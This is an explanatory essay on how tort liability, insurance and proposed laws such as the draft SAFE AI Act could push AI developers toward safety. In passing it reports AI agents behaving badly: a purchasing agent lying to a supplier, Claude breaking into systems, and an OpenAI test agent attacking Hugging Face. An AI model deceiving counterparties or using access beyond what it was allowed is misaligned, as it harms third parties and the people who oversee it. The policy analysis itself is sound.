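If a catastrophe is large enough, every defendant is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages. No AI company could pay for a pandemic, for example, and if the harm is bad enough there may be no court left to sue in. To address this, law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that look like near misses for a catastrophe.

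As a hypothetical example, suppose a flaw in a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $10 million. The developer ignores most of that loss because it could never pay $1 trillion. The same flaw has a 5 per cent chance of causing a minor incident with $1 million of damage. If a court would add $200 million in punitive damages after the minor incident, the developer's expected punitive damages are 5 per cent of $200 million, or $10 million, which equals the expected loss from the disaster.

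The attack on Hugging Face is roughly the kind of case Weil has in mind, since the damage was small next to what a similar loss of control might do at a power company. Weil's proposal would still need changes in American law. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or something similar, whereas Weil would allow them without any of these. The Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example is 200 times.

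A jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred, and expert estimates of such chances differ by factors of a thousand. Courts could use a rough schedule of penalties instead, but then the penalty might have little to do with the risk. The proposal also penalizes near misses most heavily, which gives developers a reason to conceal them, and those that cause little harm are the easiest to conceal.

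### Compulsory insurance

Legislators could require anyone who runs a powerful agent to insure against the harm it does to others. Weil supports this requirement, which would partly solve the judgment-proof problem. An owner with $2 million in assets would have to buy $10 million of coverage. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium would be $500,000 without the safeguard and $200,000 with it, so the owner would buy the safeguard to get the discount.

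This works only if the insurer can check that the safeguard exists and works. Shavell made this point about compulsory insurance in a 2005 article. If the insurer can't tell which owners are careful, it charges them all the same premium, so buying the safeguard saves an owner nothing. The insurance requirement can then reduce the incentive to invest in safety. An uninsured owner with $5 million in assets would have bought the safeguard, because it would save $150,000, but the same owner with full cover at a flat premium would not.

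Insurers have been reluctant to cover these risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that point. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company that used AI agents, but not thousands of simultaneous losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

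Other companies saw a market in insuring AI. In 2025, Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that appeared in July 2025, planned to test agents against its own safety standard and insure the ones that passed. Compulsory insurance would need this kind of testing, but a young company with few past claims can't yet know whether its tests predict losses.

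The exclusions have mixed effects on safety. A manufacturer that discovers its general policy no longer covers its purchasing agents may put better limits on them. A small company in the same position may keep using its agents without coverage, leaving the victim with a claim the company can't pay. The Aon executive's worry is serious for any insurance mandate, because thousands of agents that run on the same model can fail in the same way on the same day. Governments usually end up covering such losses, as they do for some floods and terrorist attacks, and a company that expects this has less reason to be careful.

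### Ways to owe less without becoming safer

A company can also reduce its expected liability costs by making itself look less responsible for harm, sometimes just by using a different word for the same software. The table separates what companies have done from what critics suspect them of doing.

| Move | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Calling an agent a tool to avoid duties | Workday denied being the employers' agent in *Mobley*, and Google said its AI Overviews "reflect" what is already on the web | That companies design or name products with this defence in mind |
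| Calling an agent autonomous to avoid blame | Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot said | That the excuse, where the law still allows it, leads companies to supervise less |
| Adding a human who approves everything | The backup driver of the Uber test car, and not Uber, faced criminal charges | That companies put people in such positions in order to have someone to blame |
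| Keeping fewer logs | Many organisations run their agents on shared keys, so their records can't show which agent did what | That any of them do so to avoid liability |

The two labels are the best documented of these, but mainly as arguments lawyers made after the harm. Those arguments have not worked especially well. Air Canada and Google both lost, Workday failed to get the whole case thrown out, and California has barred defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A company that expects the argument to fail has little reason to count on it when deciding whether to pay for a safeguard.

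Lawmakers can make labels less useful by basing a company's duties on what it does. A bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as a person, "including a developer", who uses or operates an AI system for itself or for a third party. Under this definition, a developer that runs its own agents is also a deployer, whatever it calls the agents.

Human approval is harder to deal with because some approvals reflect real review. If a company escaped liability whenever a person approved an action, it would have a reason to hire one clerk to click through 4,000 emails a day. But giving no credit for human review would remove a reason to do it well. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill avoids the question for catastrophic harm. It would let victims recover from a frontier developer without proving negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Since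 the clerk's approval wouldn't change what the developer owed, the developer would pay for human review only where it expected the review to prevent harm.

Owners may be most tempted to cut back on logs, though nobody has documented a company doing so for this reason. Suppose the plant has installed its safeguard, so the chance of a leak is 2 per cent. With good logs, the neighbours would win 75 per cent of the time, and the owner expects to pay $150,000. With poor logs, they would win 25 per cent of the time, and the owner expects to pay $50,000. Good logs therefore add $100,000 to the owner's expected bill. Poor logs also reduce the safeguard's value to the owner to $75,000, so an owner that plans to keep poor logs wouldn't have bought it.

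Engineers still need logs to fix faults, and a careful deployer can use them to show that the fault lay in the model. The incentive to log less is probably strongest for a company that suspects the logs would reflect badly on its own conduct.

### Making records and disclosure worth keeping

American courts can punish parties that destroy evidence, but the duty to preserve it generally begins only when a party should expect a lawsuit. A federal judge normally cannot tell a jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable without first finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Neither rule helps much if nobody created a log.

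A legislature could require companies to keep logs before any harm occurs, and have courts presume against a defendant whose logs are missing. If the neighbours would win 90 per cent of the time against an owner with no proper log, the owner's expected bill without logs rises to $180,000, and keeping good logs becomes cheaper. Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would make logging part of the developer's duty of care. Developers would have to build agents that check their constraints, are open about how uncertain their claims are, confirm important steps with the user and keep records fit for forensic use. A presumption seems fair for the deployers and developers who control the records, but it would be harsh on an individual user whose product never offered a log.

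The other approach is to reward developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers a conditional shield from liability in return for information about how they trained their models and what the models are supposed to do (VentureBeat, 2025). Illinois lawmakers received a similar bill, *SB3444*, in February 2026. It would protect a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report (Illinois General Assembly, 2026). Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, property damage of $1 billion or more, or AI-assisted development of biological, nuclear or similar weapons (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*, 2026).

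The Illinois bill gives up a great deal of liability in exchange for disclosure. Liability is already too weak for the largest harms because nobody can pay for them, and the bill would remove most of what is left. A developer that is merely careless would owe nothing for a critical harm, so adding a safeguard against such a harm would not reduce its liability. The developer must publish a protocol describing how it assesses risks and what it does about them. But it only has to state "whether and how" it will use outsiders to check this, which appears to allow it to answer that it won't. The commentary from the Institute for Law & AI makes a similar criticism of a California safety bill, warning that developers would focus on meeting the formal requirements rather than on making their systems safe.

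Both shields also reward developers for disclosing how they test and train their models, but a victim needs to know what an agent did. The supplier in the purchasing case, for example, needs someone to tell it that an agent lied on day 12.

For incidents like that one, the White House has relied on threats. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the administration's AI task force announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delay. Eastland reports that the task force did not specify the consequences. A threat of this kind can backfire, because a company that never searches its records has nothing to disclose. Anthropic found Claude's break-ins by searching its own records, and fewer companies will search theirs if the public punishes those that do.

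A better design would keep compensation separate from punishment. A developer would always pay the victim in full, but it would pay a smaller penalty if it reported the incident itself. Suppose outsiders would discover an incident one time in five, and the penalty for a hidden one is $5 million. The developer expects to pay $1 million if it stays quiet, so reporting promptly is cheaper if the penalty for doing so is below $1 million. The same discount would help with Weil's near misses, which outsiders may never discover.

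### The draft SAFE AI Act

On 2 December 2026 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the draft's liability regime as ambitious. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

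Compared with the law described so far, the SAFE clause would shift a large share of the expected liability to developers. In the plant example, a developer that now expects to bear a tenth of the harm might have to bear all of it, so the safeguard would be worth $300,000 to it instead of $30,000. The clause would also help victims like Hugging Face. To win under the CFAA, Hugging Face would have to prove intentional access, whereas under the SAFE clause the fact that nobody at OpenAI intended the attack would be part of its case.

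The clause would also make it risky for a developer to blame the agent's autonomy, because saying "the agent did this by itself" comes close to admitting that the action was unintended and that the developer therefore has to pay. Developers would instead want to show that somebody intended the action, and the obvious candidate is the user. If the manufacturer's employee had told the purchasing agent to get the price down by any means, the model's developer could argue that the customer had asked for the lie.

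Liability would therefore depend largely on whose intention counts. If only the developer's intention counts, the developer might have to pay when a criminal deliberately uses its model to rob someone, since the developer did not intend the robbery. If the user's intention counts as well, a court has to decide whether a user who applied vague pressure intended the lie. Either way, the instruction and the log would become valuable evidence, and a deployer that had given an ordinary instruction would have good reason to keep both.

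The words "third parties" also affect who could claim. Hugging Face was a third party to OpenAI's test, as the supplier is to the software firm. PocketOS was a customer, so it might have to rely on its contract, although the car rental firms that depended on its database could have a better claim. If a developer could escape liability by showing that it had taken reasonable care, it would still have little reason to limit how many agents it runs. The clause also can't by itself ensure that a small developer is able to pay, or reveal harms that nobody has noticed.

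Other parts of the proposal may help with those problems. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promised incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and left states free to adopt stronger rules. Hashim and colleagues add that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation works better than liability where a party couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, and both conditions apply to the worst harms an AI agent could cause.

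Proposed liability rules would give different parties reason to invest in safety. The Hawley–Murphy bill covers both operators and developers, with criminal as well as civil liability, but only for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their agents (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Europe, the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive has been followed by renewed calls for liability rules, including for harm that systems do during testing, before they go on sale (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

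The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, a company harmed by an agent that year would probably still have to sue under the old rules.
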